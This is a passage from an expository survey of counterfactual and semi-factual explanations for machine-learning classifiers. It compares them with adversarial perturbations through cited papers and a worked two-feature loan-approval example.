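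*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models* (Dombrowski et al., 2024) relies on such a change of coordinates. (A diffeomorphism is a smooth mapping with a smooth inverse.) According to *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026), the method drops the distance term and follows the gradient of the prediction error in the latent space. Zaher et al. object that it treats this space as flat, although equal steps in it can change the image by very different amounts. Other methods correct for this by measuring the change in pixels or in an ordinary classifier's features, but adversarial changes can exploit both measures.

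Zaher and colleagues measure the change with a network trained to resist adversarial examples, because its features match human perception better. A geodesic is a shortest path under a given measure of length. Their method builds one in two stages:

1. Join the query's latent code to that of a real image from the desired class by a chain of codes. Adjust the codes in between to minimise the sum of squared changes in the robust network's features from each image to the next.
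2. Release the far end and adjust the entire chain, now with the prediction error added. From time to time, shorten the chain to the closest image that already gets the desired prediction.

They compared this with four latent-space methods on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. The semantic margin in the table is a counterfactual's average distance to its 16 nearest training images of other classes, minus its average distance to its 16 nearest images of the desired class. A negative margin means that the image still resembles the wrong classes more than the desired one, even if the prediction has changed.

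| Method | Predictions changed | Pixel distance | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 0.73 | −0.48 |
| Latent gradient, no distance term | 92% | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| Corrected by pixel distance | 96% | 1.32 | 0.03 |
| Corrected by ordinary classifier features | 94% | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| Robust geodesic | 95% | 1.14 | 0.74 |

REVISE changed the most predictions and stayed closest to the original images in pixels, but had the worst margin. A generator that can produce varied, detailed images evidently leaves the search enough freedom to find adversarial ones. The comparison favours the geodesic method to some extent, because both the method and the margin use robust features, though from different networks. The method also starts from a real image of the desired class. The paper reports no human ratings of whether the images show the new class.

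Diffusion models offer another way to keep images realistic. They learn to remove noise from an image step by step. To make a counterfactual, a program adds some noise to the original and then removes it while steering towards the desired class y′. The direction of each step comes from Bayes' rule:

∇ log p(x | y′) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y′ | x)

The first term on the right pulls towards realistic images, and the second towards images that the classifier assigns to class y′. But the classifier has to classify images that are still noisy, which ordinary classifiers do badly.

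*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes several solutions. DiME estimates a clean image at every step and gives it to the classifier, which takes about 1,800 steps per counterfactual. DVCE needs only one pass and adjusts the classifier's gradient to stabilise it. ACE uses a first pass to find the part of the image that should change and a second to edit it. The paper's own method builds the classifier into the diffusion model, with a layer of concepts that people can recognise and switch on or off.

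### Changing the model instead

If a free search returns adversarial noise, the classifier may be at fault. When tiny changes to an input don't alter a network's prediction, the nearest input with a different prediction has to be visibly different. Altmeyer and colleagues cite earlier findings that counterfactuals for adversarially robust networks tend to be more meaningful. They also cite work in which adversarially training a group of networks made plausible counterfactuals almost trivial to generate.

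Their own method, counterfactual training, uses counterfactuals while the model is still learning. For a sample of training cases, it searches for counterfactuals and uses them in two ways:

- If the search reaches the desired class, the method compares the result with a real example of that class. Training lowers the model's score for the counterfactual and raises its score for the real example.
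- From early in the search, when no feature has yet changed by more than a small amount, it takes an altered input and trains the model to keep the original class for it.

In the loan example, training would lower the score of (4.2, 5.6) and raise the score of a real case such as F. Once the model rejected (4.2, 5.6), a free search would have to go farther and would probably end closer to the real cases. The method can also protect a feature that people cannot change, such as age, by ignoring differences in it in the comparison. The model then tends to rely more on other features.

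Altmeyer and colleagues tested this on nine datasets, comparing it with ordinary training of the same kind of network. Implausibility, measured as the average Manhattan distance from a counterfactual to real examples of the desired class, fell by 15.6% on average. The reduction was 59% for artificial data in concentric circles, about 10% for three of the four real tabular datasets, 6% for handwritten digits, and close to zero for census data. There was no significant change for artificial data with overlapping classes.

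With some features protected, counterfactuals were 18% closer on average. They were 66% closer on one credit dataset but 18% farther on another. The models also resisted adversarial changes much better, and accuracy on unaltered data fell substantially on only one dataset. But the search succeeded less often. On the census data, it reached the desired class for 68% of inputs, compared with 99% after ordinary training. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that longer searches would find more, and that the method is meant to remove close but implausible counterfactuals.

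A penalty partly constrained the searches in these tests by favouring inputs that the model scores highly for the desired class. The penalty uses only the model itself, so no generator is needed.

If a lender retrains its model, a counterfactual for the new model does not explain why the old one refused an applicant last week. A restricted search avoids this limitation. Retraining suits a lender who is still developing a model or can replace one. Altmeyer and colleagues found that the method also worked when they used it only in the second half of training, which suggests that lenders could adapt existing models. Oueslati and colleagues point out that robust training can also lower accuracy.

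### Explaining one model with another

Poché and colleagues object that a generated example uses a second opaque model to explain the first. If the example changes an applicant's savings, that may be because the classifier responds to savings or because the generator rarely produces anything else. Altmeyer and colleagues add that a model can have a plausible counterfactual and still be highly vulnerable to adversarial changes. In the interest-rate example, the restricted search shows that more income and savings would lead to approval, but not that the model is sensitive to the rate.

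A program can still check a generated input by running the classifier on it. If the prediction changes, the model would have decided differently for that input, even if the generator is poor. But a poor generator can produce an unrealistic example or miss a nearer one, so the claim to have found the *smallest* plausible change depends on the generator.

A second reply is to join the two models, which removes the mismatch between them. *Clarity* (2022) trains the classifier directly on the generator's latent codes and reports better explanations than REVISE gives for a classifier of ordinary images. Oueslati and colleagues' built-in classifier follows a similar idea. However, the resulting explanations are of the joint model, so a hospital that already uses a separate image classifier would still have no explanation of that classifier.

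Simpler conditions depend less on a second model, but they still need one. FACE needs a density estimate or a rule for linking cases, and Artelt and Hammer need a mixture of curves, but a user can inspect these more easily than a deep generator. Artelt and Hammer also criticise methods that only penalise implausible inputs, because a penalty does not rule them out. Their threshold guarantees a minimum density, but only according to their own density estimate.

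How serious the objection is depends on what the explanation is for. Leaving out a change in last month's interest rate does little harm to an applicant deciding what to do next, who can't act on it, but a developer or regulator checking the model needs to know about it. A lender should therefore give developers and regulators the unrestricted counterfactual as well as the plausible one. If one is much farther from the original input than the other, this can show that the model responds to changes that rarely occur in real data.

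## Is an adversarial perturbation a counterfactual?

When the search covers every point in the square, a program that explains decisions and a program that attacks classifiers give the applicant at (3, 4) the same answer, (4.2, 5.6). Wachter and colleagues noticed this overlap when they proposed counterfactual explanations. They cite DeepFool, which defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the prediction, and call this "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and explanation*, describe the two problems as formally equivalent. Their argument comes down to three premises:

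1. Both searches minimise the distance d(q, x).
2. Both impose the same condition, that the prediction must change.
3. Two searches with the same objective and the same condition have the same solutions.

It follows that both searches find the same inputs.

Premise 3 holds only if the distance and the search set also match, so Wachter and colleagues add "under the right choice of distance function". The conclusion that the two concepts are identical also depends on an unstated premise, that the search used to find an object defines what the object is. Freiesleben rejects this premise with an example from calculus, where a search for points at which a curve is flat returns both peaks and valleys, even though they are different things.

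Browne and Swift also see a puzzle, which they call the explanatory divide. The same calculation produces a helpful explanation for a loan applicant and an input that makes an image classifier fail for no visible reason. If counterfactuals and adversarial perturbations are the same objects, something else must account for this difference.

### Distances and possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations explain little because of how distance is measured. They object that the research mostly favours small changes to many variables, which nobody can read as an explanation. Browne and Swift agree that such changes explain little, but they point to an attack by Su and co-workers that alters a single pixel, which in most cases is enough to push the network into at least one wrong class. This change is sparse and visible, but knowing which pixel changed still doesn't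 help anyone understand the decision.

A sparse distance doesn't remove the problem in the loan example either. The nearest approved applicant by Manhattan distance, (3, 6.5), would default. Among the boundary points that tie for nearest under Wachter and colleagues' scaled distance, those with an income of up to 5 would default and the others would repay. A single distance can therefore return both correctly classified and misclassified points for the same query.

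Wachter and colleagues' other proposal is that adversarial images may not describe a possible world, because they seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift concede that such noise is unlikely to arise by chance. But people constantly see manipulated images, and networks still misclassify some adversarial images after they are printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

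The two sides mean different things by "possible". The printed images show that adversarial images can exist, but Wachter and colleagues could reply that such images are still very unlike the ones a camera normally takes. This reply relies on the plausibility condition from the previous section. That condition doesn't separate counterfactuals from adversarial perturbations, because classifiers also make mistakes on realistic inputs, such as the ordinary applicant at (4.2, 5.6). Freiesleben thinks that many adversarial images are also realistic but unlike anything in the training data, since completely unrealistic images lie farther from the original.

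Making an adversarial perturbation plausible can turn it into a counterfactual. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, 2023) computes attacks through a diffusion model, which suppresses noise-like changes, and uses the results as counterfactual explanations.

### What the features mean

Browne and Swift distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial perturbations by the meaning of their features. Income, grades and body-mass index mean something to the person who receives the explanation, while the redness of one pixel does not. They note that a list of pixel values is mathematically no different from a list of meaningful features.

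They expect counterfactuals to work for images if researchers can find out what the units inside a network represent. In their invented example, a network labels an image "building" because a unit that responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the label would have been "car". They admit that units with a clear meaning seem to be the exception. For example, researchers have found a unit that responds to cats and foxes but also to cars.

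Freiesleben objects that if meaning were the only difference between counterfactuals and adversarial perturbations, people who attack models of tabular data could use existing counterfactual methods, but they have developed their own. This is weak evidence, since researchers may want a new method for many reasons. He also cites methods that seem to produce meaningful counterfactuals for images without interpreting any hidden units.

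He gives a clearer example about loans. A bank's model has learned that applicants with more pets repay more often. An applicant claims two more pets than she has, and the model approves her. The number of pets is a meaningful feature and anyone can understand the change, but she has tricked the model. The meaning of the features affects whether a person can use an example as an explanation, but it doesn't settle whether the example is also an attack.

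### What the search is for

Freiesleben reviews the work of several researchers who distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial perturbations by their purpose. Verma and co-workers observe that attackers want changes nobody notices, whereas explanations should be sparse, realistic and feasible. Grath and co-workers contrast using counterfactuals to inform people about a change with using adversarial perturbations to hide it. Molnar, and Dandl and co-workers, regard adversarial examples as counterfactuals meant to deceive.

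Freiesleben replies that a definition should not depend on how someone intends to use the object. The purposes also overlap. An attacker may want realistic inputs because they are harder to detect, and an applicant may ask for an explanation to cheat. He imagines a postal service that reads handwritten digits by computer and pays the sender €5 whenever a letter goes to the wrong address. A fraudster would look for digits that the computer misreads, and the service would want to find the same digits to improve the system.

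Purpose still affects what people call an example, since nobody would call a lender's explanatory letter an attack. Freiesleben's framework allows for this by distinguishing a counterfactual, which is an input, from a counterfactual explanation, which presents that input in a form a person can understand. Two people can therefore use the same input for different purposes.

### Closest or merely close, right or wrong

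Freiesleben's own definitions use the ground-truth label, written here as y(x), and a radius ε chosen by the attacker:

- An **alternative** to q is any input x with h(x) ≠ h(q).
- An **ε-alternative** is an alternative with d(q, x) < ε.
- A **counterfactual** is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from q.
- An input is **misclassified** if h(x) ≠ y(x).
- An **adversarial** is an ε-alternative that is misclassified.

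By Freiesleben's definitions, an adversarial must be misclassified and close to the original input, though not necessarily the closest, while a counterfactual must be the closest alternative but may be classified correctly or incorrectly. Neither class therefore contains the other, although Freiesleben loosely describes adversarials as more distant, misclassified counterfactuals.

He supports the misclassification condition with a thought experiment about an image classifier that gives the right label to every image that has one. Given a picture of a 3, a program can still look for the nearest image that the classifier labels differently, and it might return a 9 that looks similar to the 3. But no altered image can fool this classifier, so it has counterfactuals without adversarials, and the two can't be the same thing.

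The lender's perfect model would approve exactly those applicants whose income and savings total more than 10. If the lender records both in steps of 0.1, the nearest approved applicants to (3, 4) are (4.5, 5.6) and (4.6, 5.5), both about 2.19 away, and both would repay. Without rounding, no approved applicant is nearest, because totals can be arbitrarily close to 10 but the model refuses a total of exactly 10. Freiesleben is therefore wrong to state that a counterfactual exists whenever an alternative does. His argument still holds, because it needs only one perfect classifier that has counterfactuals, and the model with rounded inputs is one.

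The thought experiment will not persuade someone who uses DeepFool's definition, which requires only a changed prediction, so the perfect classifier has adversarial perturbations too. Freiesleben appeals to ordinary usage, saying that nobody would call a correctly classified input adversarial, because it gives an attacker nothing to exploit. This seems right. DeepFool can omit the requirement that the new prediction be wrong because its changes to images are usually far too small to alter what the picture shows.

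His argument that a counterfactual must be the closest alternative is less convincing. He argues that a farther input may include changes that made no difference. Suppose two inputs get the same new prediction and differ only in that the farther one also changes the applicant's gender. Someone shown the farther input would wrongly conclude that gender mattered. The real case G, at (7, 5), has this flaw. Someone shown G would think that the applicant at (3, 4) needs more savings as well as more income, but the model would also approve (7, 4).

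The nearest input can't have this flaw under the usual distances, because undoing an unnecessary change would give a closer input with the same new prediction. But an input can avoid the flaw without being nearest. For F, at (5, 6), undoing the change in income gives a score of −2 and undoing the change in savings gives −4, so both changes are needed. Freiesleben's argument therefore supports a weaker rule, that every change in the example must be necessary given the others.

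He himself treats closeness as the minor difference. An input that is slightly too far away may still be a relevant explanation, but an input that the model classifies correctly is not an attack. Attackers may even prefer a larger change, because inputs farther beyond the decision boundary are more likely to fool other models too.

### What the formula misses without the ground truth

An applicant at (4.2, 5.6) would get the loan and default, so by Freiesleben's definitions this counterfactual is also an adversarial example for any ε above 2. F would repay, so F is not an adversarial example for any ε. F is a counterfactual only if the search is limited to the training set.

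The same calculation for the five refused training cases gives a mixed result:

| Refused applicant | Nearest approved point | Distance | Income + savings | Would repay? | Also adversarial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q (3, 4) | (4.2, 5.6) | 2 | 9.8 | no | if ε > 2 |
| A (1, 2) | (3.88, 5.84) | 4.8 | 9.72 | no | if ε > 4.8 |
| B (2, 6) | (2.6, 6.8) | 1 | 9.4 | no | if ε > 1 |
| C (6, 3) | (6.6, 3.8) | 1 | 10.4 | yes | never |
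| D (9, 1) | (9.48, 1.64) | 0.8 | 11.12 | yes | never |
| E (4, 5) | (4.36, 5.48) | 0.6 | 9.84 | no | if ε > 0.6 |

Every row uses the same model, distance and search set. Four of the six counterfactuals are also adversarial. The model's boundary crosses the true one at (5, 5), and whether a counterfactual is adversarial depends on which side of that point it falls. Applicants who reach the model's boundary to the left of the point get a loan before they can repay it, while those who reach it to the right can already repay.

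The counterfactual formula can't make this distinction because it contains h but not the ground truth y. But the search set X_cond may be any set of inputs, so we can use y to define it. If X_cond contains only the inputs that the model misclassifies, the formula returns the nearest of these with a different prediction. The answers for q, A, B and E stay the same. For C the answer moves from (6.6, 3.8) to (5, 5), and the distance rises from 1 to 2.24. For D it also moves to (5, 5), and the distance rises from 0.8 to 5.66.

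The survey by Poché and colleagues finds adversarial perturbations by searching the whole input space, without using the ground truth. As with the fixed-radius definition, this works if the model is right about the query and the true class stays the same within the radius. The query q meets this condition out to the model's boundary, but C does not, because the true class around C changes at a distance of 0.71, before the model's boundary at 1.

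For images, the search usually finds an input that the model misclassifies. Freiesleben attributes this to the training images filling a tiny part of a huge space, with only a few classes that lie far apart. The nearest image with another prediction is therefore probably unlike anything the network has learned from. He expects fewer mistakes with tabular data, where models extrapolate better and the features depend on each other in simpler ways. Researchers who work with tabular data also tend to choose distances that favor changing few features and to add constraints, which keeps the result closer to realistic data. The loan figures are invented, but they show that such mistakes can occur with only two features.

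The starting prediction may also be wrong. An applicant at (10, 1) would repay, but the model refuses them. The nearest approved applicant in the square is at (10, 1.25) and would also repay. This counterfactual leads from a wrong prediction to a right one and gives the applicant some grounds to contest the refusal. The step would still be an adversarial perturbation under DeepFool's definition, but not under Freiesleben's.

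His definition has its own gap, because it depends on the input rather than the person who submits it. Suppose the applicant at (3, 4) lies and enters F's figures. The model approves the application and the applicant defaults. But a person who really had those figures would repay, so the model has classified the input correctly and the input is not adversarial under his definition. Freiesleben's example about pets raises the same problem. The false application counts as adversarial only if a real applicant with two more pets would still fail to repay. Digital images mostly avoid this problem, since the model has to classify the picture itself.

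### Inputs without a known right answer

The misclassification condition can be met only where there is a right answer. Browne and Swift doubt that there is one for decisions about loans, job applications and bail. Anyone can check whether a picture shows a tennis ball, but a decision to refuse a loan, they argue, creates a social fact instead of describing one, so there is no ground truth outside the decision. If they are right, no loan application could be misclassified, and so none could be adversarial.

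This goes too far for a model that predicts repayment, because the lender can see whether approved applicants repay. It is more convincing about who deserves a loan. Even for repayment, the lender never finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid, and the point (4.2, 5.6) may not match any real applicant. The loan example avoids this problem only because it assumes a rule for who repays.

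Freiesleben accepts that true labels are often expensive or unknown and that he has not formalised misclassification without them. He suggests using causes instead, so that an adversarial example would be a small change that unjustly alters the prediction by changing features with no causal effect on the outcome. This fits the example of the pets and the earlier one in which a rise of 0.1 in the central bank's interest rate wins approval.

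It doesn't fit (4.2, 5.6). Income and savings both affect repayment, but the model gives savings too much weight relative to income. A test for irrelevant features alone would miss this error. Freiesleben adds that causal models are very hard to obtain, and that they may be the wrong kind of description for pixels.

### When the algorithms give the same answer

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) compare algorithms instead of definitions. One of the counterfactual methods they study is the penalised search based on Wachter and colleagues, with a weight λ on the squared distance. They compare it with DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner. The Carlini and Wagner attack minimises the squared distance plus c times a loss that falls to zero once the prediction changes.

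For a linear score with weights w, a missing score of m and a target on the decision boundary, each method has a simple solution:

| Method | Change to the query | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised counterfactual | m · w / (λ + ‖w‖²) | approaches (1.2, 1.6) as λ goes to 0 |
| DeepFool | m · w / ‖w‖² | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Carlini and Wagner | c · w | (1.2, 1.6) if c = 0.4 |

All three move the query in the direction of w, so they can differ only in how far they move it. They agree in the limit as λ goes to 0 if c = m / ‖w‖².

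The formula c · w is valid only up to c = 0.4. With c = 1 it would move the applicant to (6, 8), 5 units away. But the loss reaches zero at (4.2, 5.6), and going farther only adds distance, so the minimum stays there for larger c. The attack therefore finds the same point as DeepFool for every c of at least 0.4, a wider range than the theorem gives.

The 2021 preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues gave a different condition for the counterfactual method. It printed an optimal weight, λ = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1), at which the methods would agree exactly. This doesn't follow from the paper's own lemma, by which the change δ solves

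(w wᵀ + λI) δ = m · w,

where I is the identity matrix. The solution is the change given in the table above, which stops short of the boundary for every positive λ.

The preprint dropped a factor of 1/λ when inverting the matrix and got mλ · w / (λ + ‖w‖²). By that formula, a heavier penalty on distance would make the change longer. In the loan example, the supposedly optimal weight is 25/24, or about 1.04. With that weight, the applicant moves to about (4.15, 5.54), where the score is −0.4 and the model still refuses the loan.

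The published version corrects the formula and claims equality only in the limit. It still includes one misleading instruction, to increase λ until the score reaches its target. That is correct for the original method of Wachter and colleagues, where λ multiplies the prediction error. In the published version's formula, λ multiplies the distance, so a program must lower it instead.

### How much the bounds establish

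Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove upper limits on how far apart the answers can be. For the penalised counterfactual and DeepFool, with the target on the boundary and Euclidean distance, the bound is

‖(m/λ) · (I − w wᵀ / (λ + ‖w‖²)) − (m / ‖w‖²) · I‖ · ‖w‖.

It can be very loose, as the loan example shows:

| λ | Actual distance between the answers | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 8 |
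| 1 | 0.077 | 48 |
| 0.01 | 0.0008 | 4,998 |

The whole square is only 14.1 units from corner to corner. As λ falls, the two answers converge but the bound grows without limit, because it allows for movement at right angles to w and neither method moves in that direction. The solutions give the exact distance, which is the difference between the two multiples of w, times the length of w.

They tested the bounds on three datasets: Adult (48,842 people, predicting whether they earn over $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 defendants, predicting whether to release them on bail) and German Credit (1,000 loan applications). They used logistic regression, which has a linear score, and small neural networks, which they approximated as linear around each input. Every result stayed within the bounds. This confirms the mathematics, but staying within a bound as loose as the one for λ = 1 is little evidence that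 two methods agree.

Another pair of methods searches the latent codes of a generative model, as REVISE does. C-CHVAE produces counterfactuals, and the natural adversarial attack, or NAE, produces adversarial examples. Both look for the nearest code whose output gets a different prediction. If they share an encoder and a generator, and C-CHVAE holds no features fixed, their objectives are identical. Their answers may still differ, because both methods sample codes at random. The bound on the difference is

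L · (r₁ + r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the search radii at which the methods succeed, and L limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the code.

With the simple generator (z, z + 1) for the loan data, L is √2 and both methods need a radius of about 1.43. The bound is 4.04 even if both methods return the same applicant, because it also covers searches that go in opposite directions.

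### Similarity on real data

The more informative experiment compares which features the methods change. For each input, Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the features by their change under a counterfactual method and under an attack, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. Gradient-based methods, such as DeepFool, form one family, and methods that search latent codes form the other. The table gives the range of average correlations between counterfactual methods and attacks, over both types of model:

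| Dataset | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Adult | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.63 to 0.86 |
| German Credit | 0.92 to 0.99 | 0.44 to 0.72 |

A counterfactual method thus agrees better with an attack from its own family than with one from the other family. Whether a method searches features or latent codes predicts its output better than whether it was meant to explain or to attack. This is good evidence for the first two premises of the identity argument, at least for these algorithms.

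Some of the agreement comes from the design of the experiment. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave NAE the same encoder and generator as C-CHVAE, so those two methods solved nearly the same problem. They also used Euclidean distance throughout and let the counterfactual methods change every feature. A lender who chose a distance that favors changing few features, or who held age fixed, would probably see less agreement. With logistic regression, the theory predicts a correlation of exactly 1 between the gradient-based methods, since each should move the input along w. The measured correlations were 0.88 to 0.95, so practical details such as when a search stops evidently matter too.

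None of these comparisons uses the ground-truth labels of the altered inputs. The attacks, like the counterfactual methods, only had to change the prediction, so the experiments don't show how many results were adversarial in Freiesleben's sense. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask at the end of their paper whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models, and the answer depends on the true labels. A lender who tells the applicant at (3, 4) to aim for (4.2, 5.6) is tricking its model, which will approve a loan that the applicant can't repay. The same algorithm produced the advice that case C aim for (6.6, 3.8), but a lender who gives that advice isn't tricking its model.

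## Semi-factuals: the farthest input with the same prediction

The applicant at (3, 4) may also want to know which changes would not have helped. If their income had been 6, for example, the model would still have refused them, because (6, 4) scores −1. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called statements of this kind semifactual conditionals in *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (1947). The "if" part is false, since the applicant's income is 3, but the rest is true, since the model did refuse them. A semi-factual denies a connection that a counterfactual would assert. In Goodman's example, saying that an unstruck match would not have lit even if someone had struck it denies that striking it would have lit it.

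The word "even" also implies a scale. *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023), a survey of semi-factuals, cites the sentence "Even Neville passed the exam", which places Neville low on a scale of academic ability. Similarly, "even with an income of 6" implies that 6 is a high income and should help. "Even with an income of 1" would sound odd to a refused applicant, although the model would refuse that income too.

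### How "even if" weakens a perceived cause

McCloy and Byrne (2002), in *Semifactual "even if" thinking*, tested how such thoughts affect people's beliefs about causes. They gave 367 students a story about an Olympic runner with a sprained ankle. The runner chooses the better known of two legal painkillers, suffers nausea and fatigue, and misses a medal by a tenth of a second. Some students then read that athletes who took the other drug had no side effects, others read that those athletes had the same side effects, and the rest read nothing more. In each group, about a third of the students completed a thought beginning "if only", a third completed one beginning "even if", and the rest did neither. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 9, how far the choice of drug had caused the runner to miss a medal.

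| Condition | Average causal rating |
|---|---|
| Other drug had the same side effects | 4.26 |
| No information about the other drug | 5.25 |
| Other drug had no side effects | 6.23 |
| Completed an "even if" thought | 4.82 |
| Completed neither thought | 5.67 |
| Completed an "if only" thought | 5.23 |

Both forms of "even if" lowered the rating. Learning about a drug without side effects raised it, but completing an "if only" thought made no reliable difference. Telling students about the other drug is closer to what a lender does, because the lender supplies the alternative instead of asking the applicant to imagine one. Completing an "even if" thought also made students expect to feel less bad about the result.

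The alternative in the story differs from the facts only in the drug, so the experiment is most informative about explanations that change one feature. People can also be wrong to believe less strongly in a cause. An applicant told that an income of 6 would not have helped may conclude that income hardly matters, although 6⅓ would have been enough. Aryal and Keane warn in their survey that semi-factuals discourage people from questioning outcomes, and say that the examples should not mislead.

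### Why a more extreme case is more convincing

Researchers in case-based reasoning arrived at similar explanations through the *a fortiori* argument, which supports a claim with a case where the claim was harder to satisfy. Aryal and Keane trace this use to Doyle and co-workers in 2004. Suppose a program recommends discharging a patient with a moderate temperature. A past patient discharged with the same temperature gives some support, but one discharged with a much higher temperature gives more, because there was more reason to keep that patient in hospital.

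Doyle and co-workers took the query's nearest neighbours and ranked them by a utility,

utility(q, x, c) = sum over features f of w_f · ξ(q_f, x_f, c),

where c is the class, w_f is the weight of a feature and ξ gives the persuasive value of the difference on that feature. Experts had to write ξ by hand for every feature and class. In one user test, the researchers had to redefine it halfway through to match what users found convincing.

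The argument works for the loan model because the model never penalises an applicant for having more income or more savings. If it refuses someone who has at least as much of both as the query, it must refuse the query too. Case E, at (4, 5), is such an applicant, and its refusal guarantees the refusal of everyone with an income of up to 4 and savings of up to 5. The refusal of an applicant at (6, 4) guarantees the same for incomes of up to 6 and savings of up to 4. As a refused applicant's income or savings rise, with neither falling, their refusal guarantees the refusal of more people, so "farther is more convincing" is sound advice as long as the distance is in this direction.

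### The farthest refused applicant

The semi-factual formula keeps the distance and drops the direction. For the query at (3, 4), it gives these answers:

| Search set | Farthest refused applicant | Distance | Score | Would repay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cases | D (9, 1) | 6.71 | −4 | no |
| Within 0.5 of a training case | (9.45, 0.78) | 7.21 | −3.6 | yes |
| Every point in the square | (10, 0) | 8.06 | −5 | no |

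The distances necessarily grow with the search set. The second answer lies on the line from q through D, 0.5 beyond D. It describes someone who would repay, so the model's refusal is incorrect.

The third answer is a corner of the square. This is typical, because the point on a line segment farthest from the query is always at one of its ends. The farthest point in a box therefore tends to combine the highest and lowest values that the lender's form accepts, in this case the highest possible income and no savings.

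If the form had no upper limits, the refused applicants would fill a triangle whose farthest corner from q is (11⅔, 0), at a distance of 9.55. The model approves that corner because it scores exactly 0, so for any refused applicant there is always another one farther from q. If savings could also be negative, to record debts, the distances would have no limit. An applicant with an income of 100 and debts of 70 scores −15 and is refused, and there are refused applicants with larger incomes and debts even farther from q.

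Searching the training set for the farthest case avoids both problems, but it returns the same few extreme records to almost everyone. D is the farthest refused case for the query and also for A, B and E. Only C and D itself get a different answer. A search for the nearest case usually gives different applicants different explanations, because the result depends on what surrounds the query. A mistyped record affects that search only for queries close to it, but in a farthest-case search, a mistyped record that is extreme enough will become the semi-factual for most applicants in its class.

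The formula Poché and colleagues give for the semi-factual does not match their figure, which places the counterfactual and the semi-factual on either side of the point on the decision boundary closest to the query. For the loan query, that point is (4.2, 5.6). The refused case next to it is E, so the figure implies that E is the semi-factual, but the formula returns D, at the other end of the square.

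### Changes that cancel out

D has a more serious fault as an explanation. Its income is three times the query's, which wrongly suggests that the applicant would have been refused even with three times the income. With an income of 9 and savings still at 4, the applicant would score 8 and get the loan. D was refused because it has only a quarter of the query's savings. Its extra income adds 18 points to the score, but its lower savings remove 12, so the total stays below 0.

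The accounts of Stalnaker and Lewis explain the error. Under these accounts, what would have happened with an income of 9 depends on the closest world where the applicant has that income, which is (9, 4), at a distance of 6. D also has an income of 9, but it is farther away because it includes a loss of savings that nobody mentioned. Maximising the distance favours such additional changes. The statement "even with an income of 9 and savings of 1, the model would have refused you" is true, but it doesn't show whether income alone could help.

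Restricting the formula to one feature does not fix this. The largest single-feature change that keeps the refusal is reducing savings from 4 to 0, a distance of 4, and it is not useful to tell applicants that they would still have been refused with no savings.

The *a fortiori* argument suggests a better search set, the applicants with at least as much income and savings as the query. The formula then returns E, the only one of the five refused training cases that meets this condition, though it is also the nearest to the query. If the lender records figures in steps of 0.1 and searches the entire square, the answer is (6.3, 4), 3.3 units away. The applicant learns that more than twice the income would not have been enough on its own. This is still an argmax problem, but someone has to know in advance which direction counts as an improvement, which is easy for income and savings but impossible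 for the redness of a pixel.

### Counting reversed features

Alfano and colleagues avoid infinite distances by giving every feature only two values. Their semi-factual is the input that reverses the most features while keeping the same prediction. For example, their hiring model rejects only applicants who want both part-time work and at least $5,000 a month, so it accepts someone who asks for a full-time, on-site job at a lower salary. Reversing all three features would lead to rejection, but the applicant would still be accepted if they asked for remote work and the higher salary, or for remote work and part-time hours. These two semi-factuals tie because each reverses two features.

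Both answers reverse the place of work, which the model does not use. Reversing an unused feature increases the number of changes without affecting the prediction, so an answer with the most changes always includes it.

The converse fails, because changes can cancel out here too. Suppose an applicant asks for a full-time, on-site job at a high salary. The model accepts them, and would also accept them for a part-time, remote job at a lower salary. The farthest input with the same prediction therefore reverses all three features. An applicant who concluded that they could switch to part-time work alone would be rejected, because the model accepts part-time hours only with the lower salary.

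Searching for semi-factuals also can't be reduced to searching for counterfactuals. Alfano and colleagues check whether taking the counterfactual of a counterfactual gives a semi-factual. For the first applicant, the counterfactual is a part-time, on-site job at a high salary. Its own counterfactuals each undo one of the two changes that produced it, and neither is one of the applicant's semi-factuals.

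### One large change and few others

Another approach treats one feature as the key feature and penalises changes to the rest. Aryal and Keane's survey proposes Most Distant Neighbours, a counterpart to nearest unlike neighbours that also uses only real cases. For each feature k, the method divides the cases with the query's prediction into those with higher and those with lower values of k. Within each group it scores every case x:

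sfs(q, x) = same(q, x) / F + |x_k − q_k| / (the largest such difference in the group)

Here same(q, x) is the number of features on which x and q have equal values, and F is the total number of features. Two values count as equal if they differ by less than 20% of the feature's standard deviation. The case with the highest score for any feature becomes the semi-factual.

None of the refused loan cases agrees with the query on either feature, so the first term is always 0. The second term is 1 for the most extreme case in each group. D scores 1 for both its high income and its low savings, A scores 1 for its low income, and B scores 1 for its high savings, so the method leaves the three tied.

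If the records also held a refused applicant at (3, 6), that case would score highest, at 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, because it has the query's income and the largest increase in savings among the refused cases. At a distance of 2 it is much closer than D, but it supports the true and useful statement that savings of 6 would not have been enough on their own. However, the formula treats increases and decreases alike, so a refused applicant at (3, 1) would also score 1.5, although that case would show only that someone with lower savings was refused too.

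Aryal and Keane later separated the two aims. Their 2026 method searches for inputs where |x_k − q_k| is large and the sum of the changes to all other features is small. It accepts only inputs with the same prediction and a typical density. With income as the key feature and density ignored, (6.3, 4) changes income by 3.3 and savings not at all, while (10, 1.2) changes income by 7 and savings by 2.8. Neither input is better on both aims, so the search returns a set of answers, and the method needs a further rule to choose one.

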